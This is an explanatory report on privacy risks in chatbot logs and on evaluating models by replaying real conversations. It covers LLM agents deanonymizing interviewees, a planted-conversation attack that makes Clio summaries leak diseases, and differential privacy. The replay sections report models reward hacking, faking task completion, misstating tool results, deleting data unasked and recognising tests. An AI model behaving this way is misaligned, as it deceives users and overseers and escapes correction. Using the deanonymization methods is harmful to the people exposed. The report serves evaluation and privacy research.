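In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, 125 of them with scientists, after redacting some details. An AI interviewer had asked each scientist to describe a recent project. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used a model to select the 24 interviews that seemed to mention published work, then had an AI agent search the web for that work. Li checked the agent's most confident answers by hand and accepted six as matches, a quarter of the selected interviews and about 5% of all those with scientists. Some of the matched works were single-author theses, which identified the interviewee. Others only narrowed the possibilities to a list of co-authors. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

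Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". That is fair if participants understood the risk, but Li notes that the interviewer had told the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) went on to run much larger tests in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, listed for the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference. They mostly used accounts whose owners they already knew, so they could check whether a match was right. Some accounts belonged to users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. The team removed the links and names and tested whether AI could match the accounts to the pages again. In other tests, they split a Reddit user's history in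 two and tried to match the halves. *Recall* is the share of the people sought whom the system correctly identified, and *precision* is the share of its guesses that were right.

| Task | People sought | Candidates | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find a LinkedIn user's Hacker News account | 987 | About 89,000 | 45.1% | 99% |
| Match a Reddit user's earlier and later comments | 5,000 | 10,000 | About a third | 99% |
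| Match a Reddit user's posts in different film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 2.8% | 99% |
| Name a Hacker News user | 338 | Open web | 67% | 90% |
| Name a scientist in Anthropic's interviews | 33 | Open web | 27% | 82% |

An older matching technique, adapted from an attack on Netflix ratings, achieved 0.1% on the LinkedIn task at the same precision. The 45.1% figure is less reliable than it looks, because a separate run with the full set of candidates gave 33.0%. Adding candidates made the task harder only gradually, with recall at 90% precision falling from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. People who had written more were much easier to match. At the same precision, the system matched 3.1% of film fans who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

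These results probably exaggerate the risk to most chatbot users. A scientist who describes a published project is summarising a document that is online under their name. Hacker News users who link to their LinkedIn pages have shown they don't mind being found. The parent with the sick child may have written nothing public about the illness, so a web search may have nothing to match. Lermen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models re-identified people from Wikipedia articles but struggled with anonymised court decisions. None of these studies measured how often a stranger could trace a health conversation to a patient, which a publisher of a health dataset would most want to know.

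Some private patients, however, leave public traces. A family raising money online for a child with a rare disease posts the disease, the child's age and probably the town. Lermen and colleagues calculated that even if only one in 10,000 of the people sought had a matching profile, their system could find about 9% of those who did, and nine in ten of its guesses would be correct. So a dataset in which nearly everyone is safe can still expose a few families, and the publisher may not know which.

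People who know the patient can identify them without a search engine. The EDPB gives the example of a research institute with a table of diagnoses that the patients' relatives could have recognised. The institute concludes that the relatives are very unlikely to see the table because strong security protects it. An institute that published its data could not make that argument.

### Why a published set becomes less safe

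The text of a published dataset stays the same while the tools and information for identifying people in it improve. Two studies attacked the same set of Anthropic interviews within about two months of each other. Li accepted six identifications and the larger study accepted nine, but the comparison is rough because they selected different interviews and judged the matches by hand. In the LinkedIn task, which gives a cleaner comparison, letting the same model reason for longer raised recall from 36.0% to 45.1% at 99% precision. Newer models have since overtaken the ones used in both studies.

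New public information also makes old transcripts easier to identify. Li did not count a seventh interview because the project was probably still under review at a journal or conference, but publication of the project may reveal who the scientist is. Similarly, a patient's conversation that was safe in March might become identifiable in September if the patient gives a newspaper interview about the illness.

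The EDPB expects AI agents to further cut the time and cost of re-identification, which affects whether data legally count as anonymous. A method that takes an investigator a week may require disproportionate effort, and so not be "reasonably likely" to be used. If an agent can do the same work in four minutes, that argument no longer holds, and data that were anonymous can become personal again. The EDPB therefore advises holders to reassess the risk from time to time. A company that keeps its evaluation set private can remove any conversation that has become risky, but a publisher can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

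Lermen and colleagues suggest that researchers check whether AI agents can identify people in a dataset before releasing it. The check is cheap, at one to four dollars per profile in their web searches, and it would have shown that some of the scientists could be identified. If the agents identify no one, that shows only that the agents available at the time failed. Model providers could also try to block such searches, but Lermen and colleagues doubt that this will work, because each request looks like ordinary summarising or searching.

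### What the ibuprofen question needs

A doctor grading answers to the parent's question needs some of the details that a privacy filter would remove.

| Detail in the log | Use in grading the answer | What a filter may do | Workable change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School and town | None | Delete them as names of places | Delete |
| Parent's job | None | Miss it, if it looks only for names and numbers | Delete |
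| Child's age | Stands in for weight when working out a dose | Delete it as a personal attribute | Keep |
| Rare kidney disease | Makes ibuprofen dangerous | Delete it as health information | Broaden to "chronic kidney disease" |
| "The pink medicine" at six | May be an earlier dose of the same drug | Delete the hour | Keep, with the time of the question |

Age is an example of the conflict. The stronger method that Xin and colleagues tested hides age, sex, occupation, location and four other attributes. They had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answer the medical exam questions using the filtered patient descriptions. It got 69% right with the full text, 67% after the Azure tool and 62% after the stronger method. With no description it got 44%, so the stronger method lost 7 of the 25 percentage points that the description added. The loss could be larger for the parent's question, which has no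 list of answers to choose from and depends on two or three facts.

The time of the earlier dose is easy to overlook. The grader can do little with "at six" without knowing when the parent asked, and a publisher would normally strip the log's timestamp, which records this. Changing the message to "about two hours ago" would give the grader the elapsed time, but it would also make the question easier for a model that had no access to the current time, because with the parent's original wording the model had to work out or ask how long it had been.

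The arithmetic used in the speech therapist example helps decide what to cut. Suppose the country has 700,000 four-year-olds and the disease affects one in 20,000. Then only 35 children fit the description, even with the school and town removed. If one four-year-old in 70 has a parent who teaches at a primary school, mentioning the job cuts the expected number from 35 to 0.5, so the family is probably the only one that fits. The doctor doesn't need to know the parent's job, so deleting it protects the family without weakening the test. Replacing the disease with a group of kidney conditions that affects one child in 2,000 would raise the number from 35 to 350, but the test would lose advice specific to the disease.

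These numbers protect the family only from strangers. A neighbour who knows one small child with a kidney disease and remembers the week of the fever may still recognise the conversation. The evaluator could keep the exact disease in an internal version and publish one that names it more broadly, but a model might then pass one version and fail the other.

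## Summaries and synthetic conversations in place of real text

A company that worries released conversations could be traced to the people in them can withhold the text and release something made from it, such as topic summaries, counts, or invented conversations that resemble the real ones. An evaluator could then test a chatbot on questions about children's medicines without anyone outside the company reading a parent's conversation. The quality of the test depends on how much of the original content the released material preserves.

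### How Clio works

Clio, which Anthropic renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026, is the best documented tool for summarising chat logs. The Stanford, Oxford and METR researchers used it for their studies. It processes a sample of conversations in five steps:

1. A small model reads each conversation and records its *facets*, which are answers to fixed questions such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
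2. Another model turns one of these answers into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A standard algorithm then sorts the conversations into clusters with similar embeddings.
3. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and a short description, again with instructions to omit private details.
4. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
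5. A model rates each description for privacy, and Clio removes the ones that fail.

Analysts see only the titles, descriptions and sizes of the clusters that remain. Anthropic checked an analysis of 5,000 conversations for *Clio* and found no private information in the final output.

The parent's conversation might end up in a cluster called "Advice on medicines for children". An evaluator would learn roughly how often parents ask about doses and could give such questions a matching share of a health evaluation set. Anthropic has built tests this way. According to an online index of the system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview, Clio clusters informed 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks in a test of which tasks the model prefers.

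But the proportions are rough. Clio put 94% of 19,476 invented conversations into the right broad category, but Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that two runs on the same data produce different clusters. The appendix recommends measuring prevalence by sorting conversations into fixed categories instead. Clio also assigns each conversation to a single cluster, though about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. The parent first asked for a letter to a school, so Clio might count the whole conversation as help with letters.

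Clusters are a worse guide to how often a chatbot fails than to what people discuss with it. Claude will name a fault in every conversation if a researcher asks it to. It also tends to exaggerate, and may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic notes that its published accuracy figures cover only topics, not judgements of the model's behaviour.

A cluster description also has to fit many users, so it omits the kidney disease, "the pink medicine" and the hour that passed between the letter and the fever. An evaluator working from the cluster's title would probably write a question like "How much ibuprofen can I give a four-year-old?", and would mark the dangerous dose as correct. Clio's developers accept that it can't find rare behaviours or prove that a behaviour is absent.

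### Private details in the summaries

In *Cliopatra*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed that an outsider who adds conversations to the data Clio analyses can make its summaries disclose private details from someone else's conversation. They attacked a local copy built from Anthropic's published prompts, not the live system. For each trial, they added an invented medical conversation to 1,000 real ones from WildChat and tried to learn the patient's disease. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and had a list of possible diseases. A model that guessed from those facts alone was right 22% of the time.

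In the best-known result, the attack extracted the disease from up to 65% of the medical conversations and was almost never wrong when it gave an answer. That test used a copy of Clio running on Qwen models. With Claude models, for which Anthropic designed the prompts, the attack extracted the disease from 17% of conversations, all correctly. An attacker who knew five symptoms extracted it from 26%, but this fell to 8% in a sample of 10,000 conversations and 2% in a sample of 100,000. Anthropic's outside researchers used even larger samples.

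Clio's several privacy layers gave less protection than one might expect. Even without an attack, Claude Haiku 3, the small model in Anthropic's original version, left the disease in 49% of the facets it wrote for the medical conversations. Across the four model families that the team tested, 163 summaries revealed the disease. The model that ran the final privacy check flagged none of them, and it gave more than half of them its top privacy score, partly because they contained no names. A stronger checking model did no better.

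When the team reported the problem, Anthropic commented on how feasible the attack was, acknowledged the general risk, and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. In August it called planting conversations "so difficult that it is far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, so an attacker wouldn't know when to act, and the planted conversations would have to survive random sampling and a human review of every cluster. Anthropic also gave a privacy team at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to attack the published clusters, and that team identified no users.

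Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider planted conversations, and that opening Clio to outside researchers gives people who know a study's design a reason to plant them. Anthropic seems right that an attack on a chosen person would rarely work, because that person's conversation must also be in the sample. If Anthropic samples one conversation in a thousand, an attacker can't reach 999 out of 1,000 targets. But the failure of the privacy check matters even if an attack is unlikely, because Anthropic can't rely on a model to notice what a summary reveals.

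### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one conversation can affect what a company publishes, without relying on a model to recognise private details. Let D be a set of conversations, and let D′ be the same set with one conversation added or removed. M is the procedure that turns the conversations into a publication, and it includes deliberate random noise. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

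Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

In words, anything the company publishes would have been almost as likely to appear if the parent had never typed a message. ε (epsilon), often called the privacy budget, sets how close the two probabilities must be. A smaller ε means more privacy. δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceeding that limit, often one in a million.

With ε = 1, and leaving δ aside, including the parent's conversation can make any result at most e^ε ≈ 2.72 times as likely. A neighbour who thinks there is a 50% chance that the conversation is in the data can be at most 73% sure after reading the publication (2.72 ÷ 3.72). Someone who started at 1% could reach only 2.7%. With ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, and the neighbour could go from 50% to 99.995%.

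This limit covers one conversation. If the parent has had ten, the limit for all of them together is ten times ε, so an ε of 1 becomes 10.

The noise distorts small counts the most. Suppose each conversation has one topic, and the company adds random noise to the number of conversations on each topic. With Laplace noise, a common type, and ε = 1, each count has less than a 1% chance of changing by more than 5. A change of 3 hardly matters to a count of 10,000, but it can turn a count of 3 into 0 or 6.

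The company also can't list every topic, because listing a rare disease would reveal that someone had asked about it. So it publishes only topics whose noisy count exceeds a threshold, set so that a topic with a single conversation is published with probability at most δ. For Laplace noise the threshold is 1 + ln(1/(2δ))/ε, which is about 14 when ε is 1 and δ is one in a million. A topic with three conversations then has less than a one in 100,000 chance of being published. Lowering ε to 0.1 raises the threshold to about 132.

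The threshold is a number of conversations, not a share of them, so a company with larger logs can publish rarer topics. But a dangerous failure that has happened three times will stay hidden however large the logs are, and an overseer would most want to know about failures like that.

### Measured losses

Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google (2025) built *Urania*, a differentially private version of Clio. Urania adds noise when it forms clusters, estimates their sizes and counts their keywords. A model then writes each cluster's description from the keywords alone, so the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on the model following instructions. The team tested Urania on LMSYS-1M-Chat, a public set of conversations, and measured what share of the topics in ordinary summaries also appeared in the private ones. Each ε total below is the sum of the privacy budgets for the separate steps.

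| Total ε | Share of topics covered |
| --- | --- |
| No noise | 90.7% |
| 17 | 72.3% |
| 14 | 46.1% |
| 8 | 27.1% |
| 5 | 7.8% |

Even the setting in the last row, which is nearly useless for choosing test topics, gives a much weaker privacy guarantee than ε = 1. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest setting to about 300 at the strictest. Yet a model that compared individual summaries preferred the private ones 62–70% of the time, so a reader could find the summaries clear and not notice that most topics were missing.

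Urania's noise does help against the attack on Clio. When Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on Urania with Claude models, the share of extracted diseases that were correct fell from 100% to 65% at ε = 50 and 48% at ε = 25. Both settings give only weak formal privacy guarantees. Kairouz, one of the three researchers behind the attack, also worked on Urania. Google has since used Urania to study real requests to its image tool Nano Banana (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?*, 2026).

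Newer systems lose less. *Calliope* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) gives a model the keywords that pass the threshold and asks it to propose topics. As ε falls, fewer keywords survive and the topics become broader but still make sense. If no keywords survive, the model lists topics from its general knowledge. An evaluator could then receive a sensible list of health topics that contained nothing learned from users, and couldn't tell by reading it.

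*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) produces a table of invented rows that roughly preserves how attributes combine in the real conversations. From such a table, a regulator could estimate how often the chatbot named a dose when parents asked about a fever. On questions with definite answers about WildChat, SHIP was on average 12.7 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier method. It is still weak on long sequences of changing topics, which is a drawback for a conversation that moves from a school letter to a fever.

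An evaluator would get more from whole conversations than from a table. The usual way to produce synthetic ones is to train a text generator on real conversations, with noise and a cap on each conversation's influence, and then have it write new ones. Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) tested in *ContinuousBench* whether such text keeps the information in the original. In one test, they wrote documents about fictional creatures, repeating each tested fact about 200 times, and trained models on synthetic versions of the documents. The models learned many of the facts when the synthetic text was made without privacy protection, but generally did not when it was differentially private, even at ε = 100. The experiment measured how well models learn from synthetic text, not how well the text works in an evaluation, but evaluators can't use it to test a medical detail that it has lost.

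Private synthetic text is likely to be worse for sector sets than for general ones. *SynBench* (2025) reports that its quality falls further as the real data differ more from what the generator was trained on. The method in *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (2026) leaves out infrequent texts by design. In *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025), private systems failed on questions about rare diseases that appeared in 30 documents or fewer. The paper describes this as unavoidable, because a system that answered reliably would reveal that those patients were in the data. A better method might need fewer documents, but it would probably still miss details that appear only in the parent's conversation.

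### Simulated users

A model can also play the user in a conversation with the chatbot being tested. This lets the evaluator see how the chatbot handles follow-up questions and missing information without anyone having to release a real log.

In ChatBench, a 2025 dataset, people worked through 396 exam questions with a chatbot's help, in 7,336 conversations. A model's accuracy when it answered alone did not predict how accurate people were when they used it, which is why evaluators want users in the test. Bean and colleagues found much the same with medical scenarios. ChatBench's creators then trained a model to imitate the users, including their first question, their follow-ups and their decision to stop. But Liu, Yun and colleagues point out in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) that ChatBench's creators checked the simulator's realism only by comparing the words in its first message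 with those in the real user's first message.

To test how realistic simulated users are, Liu, Yun and colleagues took 1,000 real conversations in 16 fields, including health, law and education, and had seven user simulators attempt the same tasks. Real users typed an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2, given a persona suited to the task, produced 2,102. Simulated users also tended to reveal more about themselves, praise the chatbot more and make fewer grammatical errors. But UserLM, a model trained on WildChat to write like a user, produced 90 words and made slightly more errors than real users.

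A simulated parent would probably mention the kidney disease and the earlier dose in the same message as the question about ibuprofen, and almost any current model would then detect the danger. The real parent scattered these facts across messages or left them out. Chatbots may therefore score better with simulated users than with real ones. The study excluded conversations like the parent's because it used only those in which the user pursued a single task.

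Google's ConvApparel project tests whether simulated shoppers respond to a bad chatbot as real people do. People shopped for clothes with either a good recommendation chatbot or a deliberately poor one, and reported how satisfied they were. None of the simulators fully matched human behaviour, but those built from real conversations adapted better to the poor chatbot than one that only had instructions. If a simulated patient stays polite and accepts a vague answer, a safety test will miss the point at which a real patient would push for a number.

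Information from real logs can make simulated users more varied. In *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026), Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic had a model compare 600 real coding conversations from WildChat and list attributes on which users differed. They then gave each simulated user a combination of these attributes, chosen to reflect how often they occurred together. To test the result, they grouped the behaviour in a separate set of real conversations into clusters and measured the share of clusters that contained at least one simulated user. For GPT-5.5, the attributes raised this share from 63% to 78%. Personas from a general collection lowered it to 59%, and did the same in direction for three of the other four models.

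The study covered only coding, and a health version would need attributes taken from health conversations. WildChat is public, so the team didn't need to protect its list of attributes. A company using private logs would need to, because a combination of attributes can identify a family even without the conversation. The company could publish the attributes with differential privacy, but the combination that made the ibuprofen question dangerous would be among the first removed.

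## Replaying real conversations with a new model

A company that holds the logs can replay the real conversations internally with the model it is about to release, which preserves information that summaries and simulated users lose. The new model then receives the parent's question about ibuprofen almost as typed, with the letter to the school and the mention of the kidney disease still earlier in the conversation. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues used it to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release, and then checked the forecasts.

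### The five steps

1. The evaluator draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, Y, and keeps the prefix that ends with each one.
2. The new model, X, writes the next response to each prefix, in an environment that resembles the real product as closely as possible.
3. An automated audit searches these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
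4. The evaluator adds any important new kind to the list, fixes a grader for each kind, and counts how many responses each grader flags. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. If the company releases X, the evaluator runs the same graders on real conversations with X and compares the results with the forecast.

The evaluator fixes the graders before the release, so nobody can adjust them later to make the two numbers agree. The evaluator samples individual messages rather than whole conversations, so the rates are shares of responses, and a long conversation is more likely to be sampled than a short one.

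In the paper's notation, r_c(X → Y) is the share of responses showing misbehaviour c when model X answers prefixes from users' conversations with model Y. r_c(X) is the share that the same grader finds once X is in real use. The method uses r_c(X → Y) as a forecast of r_c(X).

Suppose c is "names a dose that is dangerous given an illness the user has mentioned". The evaluator replays 200,000 prefixes and the grader flags 24 responses, so r_c(X → Y) is 12 per 100,000. The current model's rate is 30 per 100,000, so the evaluator forecasts a large improvement. After release, the grader flags 126 of 700,000 real responses, so r_c(X) is 18 per 100,000. The forecast was right about the direction but too low by a factor of 18/12 = 1.5. A forecast of no change would have been too high by a factor of 30/18, or about 1.7.

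Chance could explain much of the gap. A count of 24 is compatible with a true rate of about 8 to 18 per 100,000, and rates based on counts of two or three are much less certain. When a grader flags nothing, the paper adds half a case to the count so that the ratio stays finite.

### What the team predicted, and when

The test covered the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, with about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of the others. All the conversations came from users whose settings let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment, help with self-harm or encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished a task that the model hadn't done. None concerned the quality of medical advice,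 so the results are only indirect evidence of how well replay would forecast dangerous dosing advice.

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses in advance:

- Replay would forecast the rates better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2.
- Replay would also beat forecasts based on Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's set of real prompts that had caused trouble before.
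- GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in more than about 0.003% of responses.

The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release it made the simulation more realistic, and it registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts in the main analysis were therefore blind to the results, but the team did not produce them entirely before the release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) simply calls them pre-registered, which a reader could easily take to mean that the team made them all before the release.

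After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes in the figures it was comparing replay with, both of which had made replay look better than it was. One was in converting Challenging Prompts scores into rates. The other was a copying error that had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

To compare forecasts, the team measured how surprising the real counts were under each one. If a forecast gives a rate p and the grader flags K of N responses, its penalty is

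−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

and a lower penalty is better. The team averaged the penalty over all the kinds of misbehaviour. On this measure, the original forecasts from before the release supported neither of the first two hypotheses (p = 0.64 and p = 0.13). The April forecasts beat Challenging Prompts clearly (p = 0.006) but not the assumption of no change (p = 0.20). With the mistakes corrected, the figures became 0.047 and 0.66. The paper says that the 0.047 should not count as confirmation, because the correction came after the team had seen the results.

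Challenging Prompts was also a fairly weak baseline on this measure. Its scores are failure rates on hard cases, so the team had to convert them into rates for ordinary use, and the team had only three earlier models to work out the conversion for each kind of misbehaviour.

### Forecasts and outcomes for GPT-5.4

The table gives six of the 20 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Forecast wrong by a factor of |
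| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misstating or inventing what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

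The first row shows replay at its best. False statements about tools more than tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and replay predicted this almost exactly. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have given no warning of the increase. But that assumption did better than replay for fabricated facts, and replay had the lower penalty for only 11 of the 20 behaviours.

Replay's forecast was closer than a forecast of no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. This comparison depends on hindsight. Nobody knows before a release which behaviours will change a lot, and a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong for those that do.

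Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model, and any forecast that gets their order roughly right will score well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the replay forecast and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change.

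The comparison on direction also rests on only 13 cases. Replay was right in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). In three of its six misses, all for extremist content, Challenging Prompts had found no failures in either model and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, replay was right in 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts in 7. Replay still does better, and it is more practical because one random sample serves for every behaviour, with no need to collect hard prompts for each.

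### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, a behaviour first seen in GPT-5.1 in which the model misuses the web browser to do sums. OpenAI classes this as *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to do what its training rewards without doing what the trainers wanted. The team's automated audit later found the behaviour in a simulated release of GPT-5.1, which is the best evidence so far that replay can reveal failures nobody thought to look for.

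The third hypothesis depends on the audit finding every new kind of misbehaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample. A behaviour at the 0.003% threshold would occur about 20 times in 700,000 responses, and would very rarely occur fewer than ten times by chance. The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4, as the team had predicted, but its only success in finding a new behaviour involved a fairly common one, which is weak evidence that it never misses.

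For GPT-5.4, the simulation estimated calculator hacking at 1.7 per 100,000, when the real rate was 35.2. A company that relied on this forecast would have thought the problem almost solved, when it had tripled. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, said that simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol showed no calculator hacking at all. This result is less reassuring because the method had so badly underestimated the same behaviour before, though OpenAI has since changed the part of the simulation it suspects caused the error.

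### How replay distorts a conversation

A replay keeps the user's messages fixed, even if the new model would have responded differently earlier in the conversation. The parent's prefix contains a letter that the old model drafted. A new model might have asked about the child's illness while writing that letter, and the parent might then have phrased the later question differently. Replay also stops after one response. If the new model asks what the pink medicine was, the evaluator never learns how the parent would have answered or what dose the model would then have recommended. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement, but they were forecasting average rates across all of ChatGPT. The missing turns probably matter more in conversations where safety depends on a follow-up question.

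The mix of conversations can also change, because people may bring new kinds of problem to a new model, especially one with new tools. And the simulation may not reproduce the product's exact instructions, software and search results.

The team separated the effect of the changed mix from that of the imperfect simulation by having GPT-5.4 answer two sets of prefixes, one from GPT-5.2's users and one from its own. For any behaviour,

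r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)]

The left side is the forecast divided by the actual rate. The first bracket compares simulated GPT-5.4 with real GPT-5.4 on conversations from the same users, so it isolates the error from the environment. The second keeps the model and environment the same and changes only the prefixes. The two errors can offset each other. If the environment halves the rate and the older prefixes raise it by half, the forecast is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of the true rate, a smaller error than either one alone.

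The largest errors came mostly from the simulated environment. If it had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they didn't generate responses with the software that serves ChatGPT's users, a problem they say they have since fixed. This is fairly good news for the method, because engineers can improve a simulation but can't know in advance what people will ask.

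Using more recent prefixes might also help. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. The changing mix of conversations may not be the only reason for this variation, because OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those weeks.

A company can check part of this before a release by replaying the current model on its own users' prefixes and comparing the result with that model's real rates. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 in July. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for deception and similar behaviour, and several errors in the second group were too large for chance to explain. To forecast changes, OpenAI then compared simulated GPT-5.6 Sol with simulated GPT-5.5, so that faults common to both simulations would largely cancel. The comparison predicted that forbidden sexual content would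 rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and that bad responses on mental health would fall by about 40%. OpenAI's statistical threshold can flag up to one in ten unchanged behaviours by chance, and OpenAI did not correct for testing many behaviours at once.

The fifth step, the check after release, has proved hard to sustain. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) published forecasts for GPT-5.5 and warned of "significant biases" in some of them. By July the simulation had changed so much that OpenAI said it couldn't fairly compare those forecasts with what had happened. For outsiders to hold a company to its predictions, the company needs to keep the old version of the simulation running until the results are in.

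### Simulating the tools

A chatbot that answers the ibuprofen question may first search the web for dosing advice. In a replay weeks later, the same search may return different pages. The problem is much worse for coding agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls to read files, run programs and change things on other computers. An evaluator usually can't restore everything to its earlier state. Letting an untested model act on live systems would be reckless because it might cause the harm the evaluator is trying to predict.

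The team's solution was to have another model play the part of the tools and write what each call would have returned. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. They gave the simulating model four aids:

- the original conversation, so that an identical call could get an identical result, including any error message
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which the model could run commands
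- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their results
- permission to read from network services, but not to change anything

To measure realism, a judge model compared the original ending of a task with the simulated one, shown in random order, and had to pick the original. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would choose the simulated ending 50% of the time. Without the four aids, the judge chose it only 11.6% of the time, which shows it could spot a poor simulation. With all four, it chose the simulated ending 49.5% of the time.

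This is a strong result, but specific to one judge. GPT-5.4 was both the judge and the simulator, and the team had tuned the instructions for both over eight rounds. The tasks also came from the subset for which OpenAI had the complete code. Later versions have scored lower, with 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). Both tests used the newer GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, so the lower scores may reflect a sharper judge more than a worse simulation. The original conversation also helps less when the new model acts differently from the old one, which is when a forecast is most useful.

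There is some sign that the simulated coding tasks predict real behaviour. The tasks suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severely unwanted actions, such as deleting stored data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' use of the new model.

### Whether the model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make the model look safer than it is. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways, using GPT-5.2 to produce the responses.

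The first was the labelling exercise, in which a separate copy of GPT-5.2 recognised nearly every conventional test but mistook only 5.38% of real conversations for tests. It labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, so replays looked like ordinary use to it. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about tests unprompted, so the other two measures used the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In tests of alignment (whether a model does what its developers and users intend), GPT-5.2 wrote that it was being evaluated in 1.2–26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The third measure was *metagaming*, any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the response. It appeared in 62–76% of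 the alignment tests and 0.12% of real conversations. On all three measures, the results for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

Newer results for coding agents are less clear. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal tasks with GPT-6 Astra and found evaluation awareness in its chain of thought in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original conversations. The originals came from a mixture of models, so the gap could mean that the replays were recognisable or just that Astra more often mentions the possibility of being evaluated. OpenAI prefers to rely on the judge's figure of 42.6%, and also reports that metagaming was almost equally common in real and replayed tasks.

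Whether the models recognised that they were being tested affects how to read the main result, which favours Astra. Graders flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's replays and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had written about being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. This can't exclude cases in which a model recognised the test but didn't write about it.

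### Failures too rare to appear

OpenAI says in its experiments the method could not measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A larger sample would lower this limit, but no sample of old conversations will reveal a failure that depends on a tool the old model didn't have.

Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for it. Suppose 2,000 of a million prefixes concern children's medicines. A random sample of 100,000 would contain about 200 of them. An evaluator who finds and replays all 2,000 and sees 40 dangerous doses can report a failure rate of 2% for such questions. These failures are 4 in every 100,000 responses overall, because such questions are only 0.2% of the total. This method would suit a health set well, provided the search for relevant conversations doesn't miss those where the danger is hard to see. It might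 miss the parent's conversation, which is mostly about a letter to a school.

### What the graders miss

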